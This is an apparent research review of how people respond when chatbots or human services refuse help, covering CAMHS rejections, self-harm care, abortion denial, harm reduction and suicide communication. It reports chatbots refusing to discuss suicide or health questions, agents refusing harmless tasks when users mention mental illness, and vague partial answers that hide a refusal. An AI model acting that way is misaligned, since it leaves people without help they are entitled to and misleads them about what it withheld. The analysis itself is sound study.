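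People who don't contact a crisis service often have reasons that giving them its number wouldn't address. MDedge describes a 2026 study led by Kate LaForge on why young adults hold back from using crisis text services. Embarrassment was a reason for 41%, and 35% preferred to solve the problem on their own. Texting already spares people a phone call, so making contact even easier would probably not persuade many of them.

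If a chatbot refused to discuss suicidal thoughts and gave a crisis line instead, and uptake matched the lower estimate for Koko's control group (16.1%), about five in six users would be left with whatever other help they could find. No one knows whether uptake after a refusal would be higher or lower than that. Users with nowhere else to turn might be more willing to call, or they might expect the crisis line to turn them away too.

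### How a refusal is worded

Experiments on refusals themselves have mostly tested their wording. Wester and colleagues presented an early experiment in 2024 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. According to the summary in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that gave information or pointed to something else.

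Zheng and colleagues adapted three of Wester's styles for a larger experiment with 480 Americans. Each participant dealt with four chatbots and rated eight replies, which the researchers had written in advance with the help of a language model. Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use against a group of people. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with an offer of related safer information, a partial answer or a full answer.

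Participants liked the full answer best, even when they were playing someone with harmful aims. Partial answers came next, and reduced positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Whether the reply matched what participants expected to get had the largest effect, and the motive had little effect.

The partial answers, however, were deliberately vague. Zheng and colleagues describe them as creating an illusion of compliance, in which the chatbot never said it was declining anything. That is quite worrying for health questions. A user who asks about drinking after taking a sedative and gets a pleasant, general reply may not notice that it omits the danger signs, and so may see no reason to ask a pharmacist. A blunt refusal would get lower satisfaction ratings, but the user would at least know to look elsewhere. One of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed likewise preferred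 refusals she could recognise.

A chatbot could keep the benefits of a partial answer without the deception by explaining that both substances slow breathing, saying that it was leaving something out, and naming the service that could supply the missing information. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a reply, so it is unclear how much of the partial answer's appeal came from its content and how much from hiding the refusal.

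In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. In February 2026 they had 599 Americans rate an AI's replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were accurate and others were deliberately false. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others were also told either that the AI could not find enough information or that it had found conflicting information.

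| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when there were four, the improvement was small enough to be chance. Even the best result was well below the middle of the scale, so the experience was still poor with an explanation. The reasons also concerned missing knowledge rather than safety. Unlike "I found conflicting information", which reflects on the AI, "I can't discuss this for safety reasons" may suggest that something is wrong with the person who asked.

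Nahar and colleagues' other main finding bears more directly on displacement. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. If people have the same preference outside the experiment, someone a chatbot refuses to help may settle for the first confident answer on a forum, even if they doubt it.

Participants rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that users are more likely to believe a chatbot's recommendation to see a doctor if it sometimes refuses requests.

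None of these studies recorded what participants did next. Wester and colleagues reported participants' frustration and how useful or appropriate a denial seemed. Zheng and colleagues mostly measured liking and frustration, and the only intention they measured was willingness to use the chatbot again. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy after each reply, then an overall rating that covered trust and the intention to use the system in future. Participants could hardly have acted anyway, because the questions were not their own and the only next step was another rating.

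Even willingness to use the chatbot again is hard to interpret, because a user who doesn't want to return may have gone to a doctor, switched to a worse chatbot or stopped seeking help.

### The trial that would answer the question

The field trials compare different referrals, and none of their participants received a refusal. Koko's control group saw a list of crisis services and could then return immediately to a platform where other people would respond to them. The wording experiments compare refusals with answers, but their participants had nothing at stake. Nepal and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested which ways of continuing a conversation best support help-seeking.

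A direct trial could ask adult users, while they are not in crisis, to agree that a chatbot may vary how it handles sensitive questions. If one of them later mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would randomly give either a careful answer or a refusal, both with the same referral, so the groups would differ only in whether it engaged with what the person said. The researchers would ask a day later what each person did first, and a month later whether they had talked to a professional, a crisis line or someone they trust. Each group could also get its own phone extension or web link, so that the crisis line could count contacts without identifying callers and the results would not depend entirely on self-report.

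The trial would need to be fairly large. In the invented rates used earlier to illustrate the four paths, 26.5% of refused users and 32.0% of answered users reached human help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,070 people in each group at the end of the month. If only 41.3% answered the follow-up, as on Koko, they would have to start with about 5,200 people in total. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that suggest suicidal planning or intent, so a large company could find enough participants. Measuring whether a refusal makes people less willing to speak up in their next crisis would take longer and need many more participants.

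These experiments are ethically difficult because if either the refusal or the answer turns out to be harmful, some people who received it will have been harmed so that others could learn about it. Medical researchers usually justify randomisation by pointing to real disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Mental health professionals do disagree here, so that condition is probably met, and chatbots already give both kinds of reply without anyone learning from the results. But many clinicians would find it hard to let software choose a reply at random for a person who has just described a plan to die.

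Researchers could exclude anyone who seems to be in immediate danger and give those people the best response available. This would make the trial much easier to defend, but it would also remove the people who matter most to the argument. Jaroszewski and colleagues accepted a milder version of this trade-off. They let users who were very likely to use a crisis service skip the messages about barriers, because delaying those users would have been wrong. As a result, the trial did not test the messages on everyone in the treatment group.

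The Koko trials also raise a problem of consent. In the first, users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, and a Harvard review board approved the analysis of the anonymous data afterwards. The later experiment, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, also relied on Koko's terms and privacy policy. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, condemned this experiment for using unproven methods on people who might be suicidal. Morris replied that a consent form at that moment would have driven many people away from the help on offer.

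The Dutch trial shows that asking for consent is feasible in at least one setting. Van der Burgt and colleagues obtained explicit consent from everyone and recruited faster than they had expected. But their participants were already on a helpline's website and may have been unusually willing to help. Consent would also create a problem specific to refusals, because people who know that a refusal might be part of an experiment can tell themselves that it isn't about them. The trial could then understate how much a real refusal hurts. Asking for consent weeks beforehand would reduce this effect but not remove it.

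Researchers could begin with questions where a delay does little harm, such as how to sleep better or which kinds of contraception are available. They could also have the chatbot refuse, ask the user what they plan to do next, and give the full answer a few minutes later. A review board would probably approve that design more readily. But it would mostly record intentions, which poorly predicted what people did in both the Koko and the Dutch trials.

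## People turned away by human services

Nobody has run that trial, but researchers have tracked where some people went after clinics and hospitals turned them away. In these studies a person refused the request, often because the service was full, so the findings apply to chatbots only by analogy.

### Children whose referrals were rejected

In Britain, a child with serious mental health problems usually needs a referral from a doctor or school to the local child and adolescent mental health service (CAMHS), which decides whether to see them. Public Health Scotland's *Child, adolescent, and psychological therapies national dataset (CAPTND)* shows that Scottish services accepted 61.5% of referrals in the last quarter of 2025, down from 69.9% a year earlier. The number of referrals they did not accept was 3,580 in the first quarter of 2026, 36% higher than in early 2025, according to the Royal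 College of Psychiatrists' *New referral data highlights need for better joined-up care for children* (2026).

The Scottish Government's *Rejected referrals to child and adolescent mental health services* (2018) looked at what families do after a referral is rejected. Its researchers examined the records of 285 referrals that seven health boards had rejected in one month, held interviews and group discussions, and surveyed 253 young people and relatives online.

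Just under a quarter of the survey respondents contacted another service after the rejection, and about as many used online or other resources. A fifth asked for a new referral, and more than a tenth paid for private help. More than half of the 87 young people surveyed did nothing.

Withdrawal was the most common response the young people reported. But people with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a survey, and a teenager who did nothing may have had a parent phoning charities for them. The audit also did not establish how many of those who contacted another service got help from it.

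In the records, 66% of rejections from child and adolescent mental health services (CAMHS) included signposting, or naming somewhere else to go. Only 42% of survey respondents felt they had received any. The two figures describe different groups, but the interviews suggest how such a gap could arise. Some letters went only to the referring doctor. One young person waited all summer for an appointment before phoning the doctor and learning that CAMHS had said no. Others had already tried what the letter suggested, or found it generic. A chatbot's referral reaches the user immediately, but it can be just as generic.

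Young people most often remembered being told that their case was not serious enough. One wondered, "am I not worthy of help". Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services (CAMHS) told one family that their daughter's self-harm was not severe enough for support and that they could return to their doctor if things got worse. Many concluded that CAMHS would see only children in immediate danger. If a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, users might instead learn to sound less ill to keep the conversation going.

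Asking again works for some people. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a STAndardised DIagnostic Assessment* (Sayal, Wyatt and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,225 English children with emotional difficulties for 18 months after a non-urgent referral. The trial tested a diagnostic questionnaire, which made no difference, so its two groups can be considered together. Child and adolescent mental health services accepted the original referral for 44% of the children and had accepted at least one referral for 60% by the end. About 27% of the children turned away at first (187 of 683) therefore got in later. Only 32% of all the children had started any treatment. Retrying with a chatbot takes seconds, so its users can make many more attempts.

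### Rejection and scarcity

Official counts of rejected referrals combine very different events. *Referrals for suicidality to a UK child and adolescent mental health service* (Moore, Salonia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 560 referrals made to a Scottish CAMHS in the first halves of 2019 and 2022, all of which mentioned suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The service had recorded 97 of them as rejected.

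| Reason for the rejection | Referrals | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already on the waiting list | 27 | Two moved up the list and 25 kept their place |
| No evidence of a serious mental health problem | 26 | CAMHS directed 18 elsewhere and took no action on eight |
| Already in treatment with CAMHS | 15 | Treatment continued |
| Over 18, or at least 16 and out of school | 14 | CAMHS sent 13 back to try adult services, and one was already there |
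| Incomplete, without consent or from outside the region | 10 | CAMHS sent them back to the referrer |
| Not recorded | 5 | Unknown |

In 42 of the 97 cases, the child was already in treatment or waiting for it. The eight referrals on which CAMHS took no action are the closest to an outright refusal, and all eight concerned passive thoughts of suicide. The label "rejected" can also hide serious cases, including two 16-year-olds who had recently attempted suicide and whose referrals were rejected on age. One was already seeing adult services, and CAMHS asked the referrer to start again with adult services for the other.

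Being turned away may do less harm when another service takes over. *Tracking the 3-year trajectory of referrals to an early psychosis intervention service* (Pitigala, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 people whom a New Zealand service accepted with 221 it declined. According to the records, 88% of the declined group got a referral to community mental health care. Over three years, the two groups did not differ significantly in emergency visits for self-harm or in psychiatric admissions. Two people in the accepted group and three in the declined group died by suicide. With outcomes this rare, the study could have missed a real difference, and the groups were not alike to begin with. However, of the 70 people declined because there was no evidence of psychosis, 13 had a diagnosis of it three years later.

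Scarcity explains some of what rejected families do. In *Experiences of youth and caregivers waiting for mental health services*, a British interview study, young people still waiting for CAMHS turned to school counsellors, charities and private services, much as rejected families do. A mother quoted in *Snakes and Ladders* had spent thousands on private treatment because her daughter could not wait any longer. These families looked elsewhere because help was slow, so a rejected family might well have done the same if CAMHS had accepted them onto a long waiting list.

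Rejection itself seems to discourage some people from seeking help. Several young people interviewed for *I’m just a long history of people rejecting referrals* saw no point in engaging with services if their referrals were always going to fail. But some had also had bad experiences of care, which could have put them off anyway.

Some rejections depend on who is asking. Ashworth, Bray and colleagues (2025), in *'Accumulating harm and waiting for crisis'*, surveyed 300 British parents who had sought mental health care for an autistic child. Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services (CAMHS) declined to assess 44.8% of the children referred to them, though the true rate may be lower because the parents volunteered through social media and parents' networks. One parent reported being told that "anxiety is part of autism". Many parents then sought private help. Similarly, in Yildirim's test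 of AI agents, some refused harmless tasks more often when the user mentioned a mental health condition.

### Emergency care after self-harm

Emergency departments in England manage about 220,000 episodes of self-harm a year, according to *Experiences of care for self-harm in the emergency department* (O'Keeffe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021). A patient can have a wound stitched there and still leave feeling that nobody dealt with the reason for it, which is similar to having a request for help deflected.

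*‘Relieved to be seen’* analysed 102 written survey responses from patients and carers about the assessment staff do after self-harm. More than a third said they had become less likely to seek help or engage with an assessment, or more likely to leave without one. A man aged 18 to 24 left believing there was "no point" in going to an emergency department the next time he was suicidal. Good care had the reverse effect, and some people felt less suicidal after a compassionate assessment.

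Other people's experiences can also put someone off seeking help. *Needs and fears of young people presenting at accident and emergency department* (Owens, Hansford and colleagues, 2016) describes an online forum where 31 people aged 16 to 25 discussed self-harm. The participants avoided emergency departments whenever they could, partly because of what had happened to others. Stories about chatbot refusals circulate online too, and might discourage people who have never been refused themselves.

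Both studies rely on what volunteers said about themselves. Hospital records show that many patients do come back. *Evaluation of a national clinical programme for the management of self-harm* covers 31,970 visits to 15 Irish emergency departments between 2012 and 2017. Patients with a recent history of self-harm returned within three months in 33.5% of cases, compared with 7.2% for other patients.

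The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because someone who has taken an overdose may have little choice about going to hospital. People are most likely to skip the visits they would otherwise make before hurting themselves, and hospital records don't include skipped visits.

### Follow-up care and personal handovers

Many patients leave an emergency department without follow-up arranged. In the Irish hospitals, 44.8% of discharged patients received a mental health referral, and in 15.4% of visits the patient left before getting one. *Suicidal behavior in persons attended in out-of-hospital emergency services in Spain* reports that 69% of 554 people in Málaga had a mental health follow-up scheduled.

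Most people who do get an appointment keep it. *Young people who self-harm* followed patients of all ages for a year after self-harm, and 97 of the 115 (84.3%) referred to a community psychiatric service attended. Attendance was nearly as high among those aged 16 to 24. The overall rate is more than twice the higher estimate for Koko's control group, which saw an automated list of crisis services. Hospital patients differ from Koko users in many ways, but the kind of referral probably explains part of the gap. Patients with an appointment have a time, a place and someone expecting them, while users given a phone number have to do all the work themselves.

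Attendance doesn't prove that the care helped. In the same study, patients who received hospital or psychiatric care were more likely to harm themselves again than those who received no further mental health care. This is most likely because staff arranged more care for people in greater danger.

In a warm handoff, a stronger form of referral, one professional introduces the person directly to the next. *Social prescribing for suicide prevention* contrasts this with signposting, where people receive advice and have to follow it without help. The clearest numbers come from help with social needs such as childcare and heating. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 41% of children connected with an education resource after a direct referral, compared with 18% after an indirect one. For attendance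 at a child development programme, the figures were 25% and 11%. In another study, the share of patients who connected with a service rose from 5% to 75% when referrals became direct, though an increase that large may partly reflect other changes.

Extra help does not always get people to the outside service. In a third study from the review, some people got an on-site helper as well as an indirect referral. They were not clearly more likely than the comparison group to use the outside service (21.4% against 17.4%), but many more of them connected with the helper (32.8% against 4.4%).

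The evidence for suicidal patients is encouraging but less specific. *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes* cites a meta-analysis by Doupnik and colleagues that associated brief suicide prevention interventions in acute care with better links to follow-up care and fewer later suicide attempts. These interventions can include more than a handover, so the result doesn't show how much an introduction alone would help.

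A chatbot could offer something similar by connecting users live to a crisis counsellor. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls the effect of such handoffs a research priority and notes that designers would have to decide what happens when no counsellor is free. Varadarajan and colleagues found that some users would not welcome the connection.

### Women denied an abortion

Studies of abortion clinics give clearer evidence of what people do after being turned away, because the request is definite and researchers can find out whether the woman eventually got an abortion. *Denial of legal abortion in Nepal* reports interviews with women six weeks after they sought an abortion at a clinic. In the month when the sample best reflected abortion seekers nationally, clinics had denied 11% of the women. The full sample contained many more women at ten weeks of pregnancy or later, whom clinics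 turned away much more often. Altogether, clinics denied 808 women an abortion at their first visit.

| Outcome six weeks later | Women | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had an abortion at the same clinic after all | 72 | 9% |
| Had an abortion elsewhere, a miscarriage or a stillbirth | 477 | 59% |
| Still pregnant | 259 | 32% |

Most of these women seem to have persisted, and those who succeeded did so within six weeks. The share who persisted is uncertain because the middle row includes pregnancies that ended on their own, and because some of the women who were still pregnant may have kept looking. "Elsewhere" could mean a better-equipped hospital or an unsafe provider, so the figures don't distinguish redirection from displacement.

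The reasons for denial varied with the stage of pregnancy. At ten weeks or later, 84% of denials were because the pregnancy was too advanced. Before ten weeks, the most common reason was that no provider was available (26%), and 19% of the women were told they had come too early.

A woman's chance of getting a referral depended partly on which provider she saw. In *Providers' perspectives on denial of abortion care in Nepal*, 28% of providers said that when they turned women away for advanced pregnancy, they neither checked whether the law allowed a later abortion nor referred them elsewhere. About a quarter turned women away because they lacked medicines, skilled staff or other capacity. A third sometimes refused women for reasons with no basis in law or clinical standards, such as being unmarried and coming alone. A woman who is told only "no" can't tell why she was refused or whether another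 clinic would help her.

Many of the women interviewed in Tunisia for *‘This Is Real Misery’* were referred to another provider on the day a clinic denied them an abortion, but some were denied at several places. One woman said she was told first that she was too early in her pregnancy and later that she was too far along. Other women were never explicitly refused, but they faced so many logistical and bureaucratic obstacles that the researchers counted these as a form of denial. This kind of denial, like a chatbot's deflection, is easy to miss, and a woman may lose weeks before she recognises it.

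### How far the parallel holds

A user refused by a chatbot hasn't waited months or had to persuade a doctor to write a letter, and can try another chatbot within seconds. That should mean more retrying and displacement, and less withdrawal, than in the Scottish survey.

But many of the people in the health service studies had someone pressing for help on their behalf. A parent was the main participant for 87% of the children in Sayal and colleagues' trial, and families in the Scottish Government audit who felt better supported tended to credit a persistent referrer. Chatbot users may have no such person, particularly if they have no other support or have told nobody that they ask a chatbot for advice. These users may behave more like the Scottish teenagers who did nothing than like the parents who kept asking.

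The women in Nepal are probably a poor guide to how suicidal users respond to a refusal. The women knew what they wanted and had a deadline, whereas people with stronger suicidal thoughts tend to be less inclined to seek help. The women's persistence may be a better guide to how people act when a chatbot refuses to answer a factual question about contraception or drugs and they still need the answer.

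Human services and chatbots also tend to turn away different people. The child and adolescent mental health service (CAMHS) that Moore and colleagues studied was more likely to accept a child after a suicide attempt than one with passive thoughts of suicide. In audits, chatbots declined questions more often as the danger rose. Users whom chatbots refuse may therefore be at greater risk than children whose referrals fail, so judging chatbot refusals by those children's outcomes could make the refusals look safer than they are.

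A chatbot doesn't refuse users because it lacks capacity, but it may refer them to a service with a waiting list. If a Scottish teenager follows a chatbot's advice to seek professional help and a doctor refers them to CAMHS, they have about a 60% chance of being accepted, based on the rate for late 2025. About 40% of teenagers in this position would therefore be turned away a second time, by a human service.

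## What happens when information on drugs, sex and suicide is offered or withheld

Harm reduction services try to lower the damage from risky behaviour without first requiring people to stop. For example, they give clean needles to people who continue to inject drugs. Critics object that this encourages drug use and keeps people away from treatment, and the same argument could justify a chatbot that declines questions about drugs. Researchers have tested both claims, as well as related claims about sex education and conversations about suicide.

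### Supervised injection in Vancouver

In 2003, Vancouver opened Insite, where people inject drugs they have brought with them while medical staff watch for overdoses. *Rate of detoxification service use and its impact* (2007) linked the records of 1,031 Insite users to those of residential detoxification centres, where people stay while they come off a drug. The users' odds of entering one of these centres were 32% higher in the year after Insite opened than in the year before, with a plausible range of 11% to 58%. People who had been through detoxification were also more likely to start methadone or another long-term treatment, and they visited Insite less often, with 24 visits in the month before detoxification and 19 in the month after.

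Because the study used records, the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it compared the same people before and after Insite opened, with no similar group elsewhere. Some may have started visiting Insite when their drug use was at its worst, and would have needed detoxification that year anyway.

Contact with staff may explain part of the increase. *Supervised injection site accelerating initiation into detox*, from the B.C. Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS, reports that 185 of the users (18%) began detoxification during one follow-up period, and that contact with Insite's addiction counsellor was among the strongest predictors of starting sooner. *Injection drug use cessation* (2011) followed 1,090 users and found that those who had met the counsellor entered addiction treatment at 1.54 times the rate of those who had not. Regular visitors entered at 1.33 times the rate of other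 users. But people who seek out an addiction counsellor have often half decided to stop, so these figures probably overstate the counsellor's effect.

Results from a later expansion suggest that the staff need not be clinicians. In December 2016, Vancouver added five overdose prevention sites, which are less formal and often staffed by people who have used drugs themselves. The Recovery Research Institute's *Expanding overdose prevention sites in Vancouver, Canada, has beneficial health impacts* summarises a study by Kennedy and colleagues of 745 people who injected drugs. The share in addiction treatment was 64.6% at the start of the study and 69.1% in the month after the expansion. Six months on, it was about seven percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. There was again no comparison city, and the province was also responding to a surge in overdose deaths in other ways.

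A before-and-after study by Kerr and colleagues, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Benefits of a Supervised Consumption Facility*, found no measurable worsening in injecting after the Insite facility opened and a substantial fall in the number of people starting to binge. These findings count against the claim that such facilities encourage drug use.

All of this evidence is observational. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* rated the evidence from reviews of supervised consumption as low or very low certainty. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, concluded that the sites prevent deaths on the premises and connect people to health services, but that their effect on population-wide overdose deaths is unclear. If a site drove people away from treatment, I would expect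 some sign of it in the Vancouver studies, but they all suggest the opposite.

### Needle exchanges and the trip to treatment

The most quoted figure on needle exchanges comes from Seattle, where people who had just started using an exchange were five times more likely to enter drug treatment than people who had never used one (*Reduced injection frequency and increased entry and retention in drug treatment*, 2000). *Three decades of research in substance use disorder treatment* (Jakubowski, Fowler and Fox, 2023) gives the plausible range as 1.44 to 17.7 times, so the true effect could be modest. In Baltimore, recent exchange users had 1.71 times the odds of entering treatment.

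People who use needle exchanges differ from those who don't in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. Jakubowski and colleagues note that exchange clients use illicit opioids more often than other people seeking treatment and are more likely to share syringes. Heavier use might give them more reason to get treatment, or it might make treatment harder to manage. The Seattle study also found that former exchange users were 3.5 times as likely as people who had never used an exchange to have stopped injecting, as one would expect, since people who stop injecting no longer need needles.

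One randomized trial, *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency* (Fisher, Fenaughty and colleagues, 2003), gave some people who injected drugs access to a needle exchange and trained others to buy needles from pharmacies. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ in how often they injected or in how often their urine tested positive for morphine or amphetamine. This is good evidence that the exchange did not encourage injecting, although only 369 of the 600 participants were still in contact at 12 months.

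The Anchorage trial resembles a comparison between answering a request and refusing it with a referral, and it caused a similar ethical dispute. *Out in the Cold* (Armstrong and Pustil, 1997) describes advocates who wanted to stop the trial because the needle exchange would turn the control group away with a list of pharmacies. That group still learned another way to get clean needles, so the result can't show what happens to people who get neither the needles nor the information.

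Other trials, run inside exchanges, tested how best to get clients into treatment. The Baltimore results below, from Jakubowski and colleagues' review, show the share of people who entered treatment with methadone or, in the case management trial, a similar medicine.

| What staff added to a referral | With the addition | Referral alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 50-minute motivational interview | 8% | 9% |
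| Eight motivational sessions and 16 group meetings | 20.2% | 16.1% |
| The same sessions and meetings, plus financial incentives | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Case management | 40% | 26% |

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. It is the approach in the table that a chatbot could most easily imitate, but a single session made no difference. Case managers also talked with clients about their strengths and goals, but then connected them to services. The more of this help people used, the more likely they were to get into treatment, though people who were already motivated may have used more of it.

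How easy it is to get treatment matters at least as much. In a small trial in Malmö, Sweden, 94% of needle exchange clients given only a referral entered treatment, compared with 95% of those who also had a case manager. In New Haven, only 60% of 442 appointments led to treatment, and the obstacles included delays and lack of insurance. A chatbot's referral would presumably work far better in Malmö than in New Haven, however it was worded.

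### When a site closes

Closing a service creates a natural experiment in withholding help. In September 2024, Alberta's government announced that it would close the overdose prevention site in Red Deer, which shut on 31 March 2025. Day, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) compared 381 of its clients with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. CATIE, a Canadian health information organisation, reports that the share of Red Deer clients receiving methadone or a similar medicine in a given week rose from 9.9% before the announcement to 16.1% after the closure, while the share in Lethbridge rose from 12.0% to 14.4%.

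Red Deer's share rose by 3.8 percentage points more than Lethbridge's, or about 14 extra people in treatment in a typical week. It looks as though people were redirected to treatment. Nathaniel Day, the lead author, told Global News that the people supervised consumption is meant to reach "can be helped".

*Critical Appraisal of “Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure”* (2026), by researchers at the Ontario Drug Policy Research Network, offers a simpler explanation for the increase in treatment. In December 2024, while the Red Deer site was still open, a mobile addiction clinic started work in its car park and drove people to a nearby treatment clinic. Lethbridge had no similar service. Treatment numbers in Red Deer began to rise before the site closed and drifted down afterwards. The new clinic could have caused the whole increase, in which case people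 were responding to extra help rather than to the site's closure.

The study can't establish that the closure was safe, either. Only 11 deaths occurred in the 26 weeks before and after it, and ambulance calls for overdoses would have had to nearly double for the study to reliably detect a change. Weekly hospital admissions did rise relative to Lethbridge. Across the city, opioid-related ambulance responses rose from 124 to 263 between comparable nine-month periods, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026). This increase doesn't prove that the closure caused harm, because carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, was also found in a larger share of the city's drug deaths, 36% in 2025 compared with 4% in 2024, according to CATIE.

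The critics also object that the research centre behind the study is an agency of the government that closed the site, and that Day had been a paid expert witness for Ontario when it defended its own closures. Several critics study harm reduction for a living, so neither side is neutral. Even so, the timing of the mobile clinic is a strong objection.

Another Canadian closure seems to have had worse results. *Scoping out the literature on mobile needle and syringe programs* describes interviews by MacNeil and Pauly with clients and staff after a fixed needle exchange shut, leaving only a mobile service. They reported that clients reused needles more and that workers lost touch with vulnerable people. Interviews can't show how common these problems were.

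If closing a site like the one in Red Deer helps anyone, it is probably because someone is waiting outside to drive people to care. A chatbot that declines a drug question and recommends a doctor also withholds a service, but it doesn't help the user get to the doctor.

### Drug checking

In drug checking, people bring in a sample and staff tell them what it contains. The service mainly supplies information, so it resembles a chatbot's answer more closely than handing out needles does.

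Tobias, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Risk reduction behaviours following the detection of unexpected drugs*, surveyed 447 people who had used drug checking at 22 sites in British Columbia. Of the 174 whose sample contained an active drug they hadn't expected, 24.1% did something to lower their risk, most often throwing the drug away or taking less. Among the others, 13.5% did. After adjustment for other differences, people with an unexpected result had 2.24 times the odds of acting to lower their risk.

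Information changed what some people did, but about three-quarters of those who got a worrying result reported no safer behaviour. Many used opioids at least weekly, and someone who faces severe withdrawal without a dose can't easily throw the drug away. Results look better among people who use drugs at parties. In *Harm reduction behaviours and harm experiences of people who use 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)*, a New Zealand survey, 53.3% of the 246 people who had used a drug-checking service said it had changed how they took drugs. Most of the rest thought they were already being safe.

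Much drug checking research records intentions, a weakness it shares with research on crisis lines. Tobias and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 90 publications, of which 22 reported what people intended to do and 16 reported what they did. The review (Maghsoudi, in *Drug checking services for people who use drugs*) concluded that checking appears to influence both intentions and behavior. One of its studies, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Checking Services*, linked intentions to outcomes. People at a supervised injection site who planned to take a smaller dose had 0.41 times the odds of an overdose.

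There is little support for withholding safety information from people who are going to use drugs anyway. The evidence doesn't cover people deciding whether to try drugs for the first time, because hardly any of them visit a needle exchange. It also concerns information that makes drug use safer, not instructions for making a drug or hiding it from a doctor. A chatbot can decline to give those instructions and still explain which mixtures are dangerous.

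### Sex education

For years, the US federal government paid for programmes that taught young people to abstain from sex until marriage and did not promote contraception. Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues (2007) evaluated four of them for the government in *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*. They randomly assigned just over 2,000 young people to a programme or to whatever their community normally offered, and surveyed them again four to six years after they enrolled.

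In both groups, 49% had never had sex, and the average age at first sex was 14.9 among those who had. The programmes did not achieve their main aim. The groups were also equally likely to have had unprotected sex, which some opponents had feared the programmes would increase. The control group could still have ordinary sex education, and the programme group could learn about condoms elsewhere, so the trial tested the addition of abstinence lessons. It is weaker evidence about what happens to someone who can't find the information at all.

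Fuller information does not appear to lead to more sex. Chin, Sipe and colleagues (2012) reviewed 66 studies of programmes that covered contraception and safer sex as well as abstinence. On average, participants reported less sexual activity, more use of protection and fewer pregnancies. Most of these outcomes were self-reported, however, and teenagers who had just finished a course on safer sex may have given the answers they thought were expected.

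Studies that relied less on self-report found smaller effects. In *School-based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents*, Mason-Jones, Sinclair and colleagues (2016) pooled eight large randomised trials and found that education alone had no demonstrable effect on infections or pregnancies. In *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births*, Mark and Wu (2022) used birth records and found that federal funding for more comprehensive programmes reduced teenage birth rates by a little over 3% in the US counties that received it.

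These results leave open how much sex education helps, but they give almost no support to the fear that it leads young people to have sex. A chatbot's refusal to explain how contraception works is unlikely to delay anyone's first time, and it may leave the person who asked without an answer they need that night. The comparison with lessons is loose, because a school decides what to teach and when, whereas chatbot users choose what to ask.

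### Talking about suicide

*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) found no evidence for the common worry that raising the subject of suicide will put the idea into someone's head. The study included 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. It randomly assigned classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide, and gave everyone a second survey with the questions two days later. Students who had already answered them were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Those who were depressed or had attempted suicide before seemed, if anything, slightly better off for having been asked.

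*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. A later meta-analysis by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found small reductions. These results undermine the idea that a chatbot protects a user by avoiding the word "suicide". But people in these studies usually answered questions once or a few times, with researchers available if something went wrong, so the reviews don't show that months of nightly conversation with a chatbot are safe.

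Stories about people who got through a crisis may also help. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) analysed 497 Austrian press reports related to suicide, and found that suicides tended to fall after reports about people who had considered suicide and coped in some other way. That was only a correlation, but when Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) pooled randomised trials of such stories, they found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. They found no clear effect on attitudes to seeking help or intentions to do so.

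### Information about methods

Details about how people die by suicide, however, may do harm. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun et al., 2020) found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage gave the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting on suicide was not associated with a rise. The harm seems to depend on what the coverage contains rather than on the subject alone.

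These studies compare periods before and after an event, so a famous death might have an effect regardless of what newspapers print. The rise in suicides by the same method is harder to explain that way, but people who would have died anyway may have chosen a different method. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) found some sign of this in New York City after the publication of a book of suicide instructions. Deaths by the method the book recommended rose from 8 to 33 in a year, but the total number of suicides did not rise.

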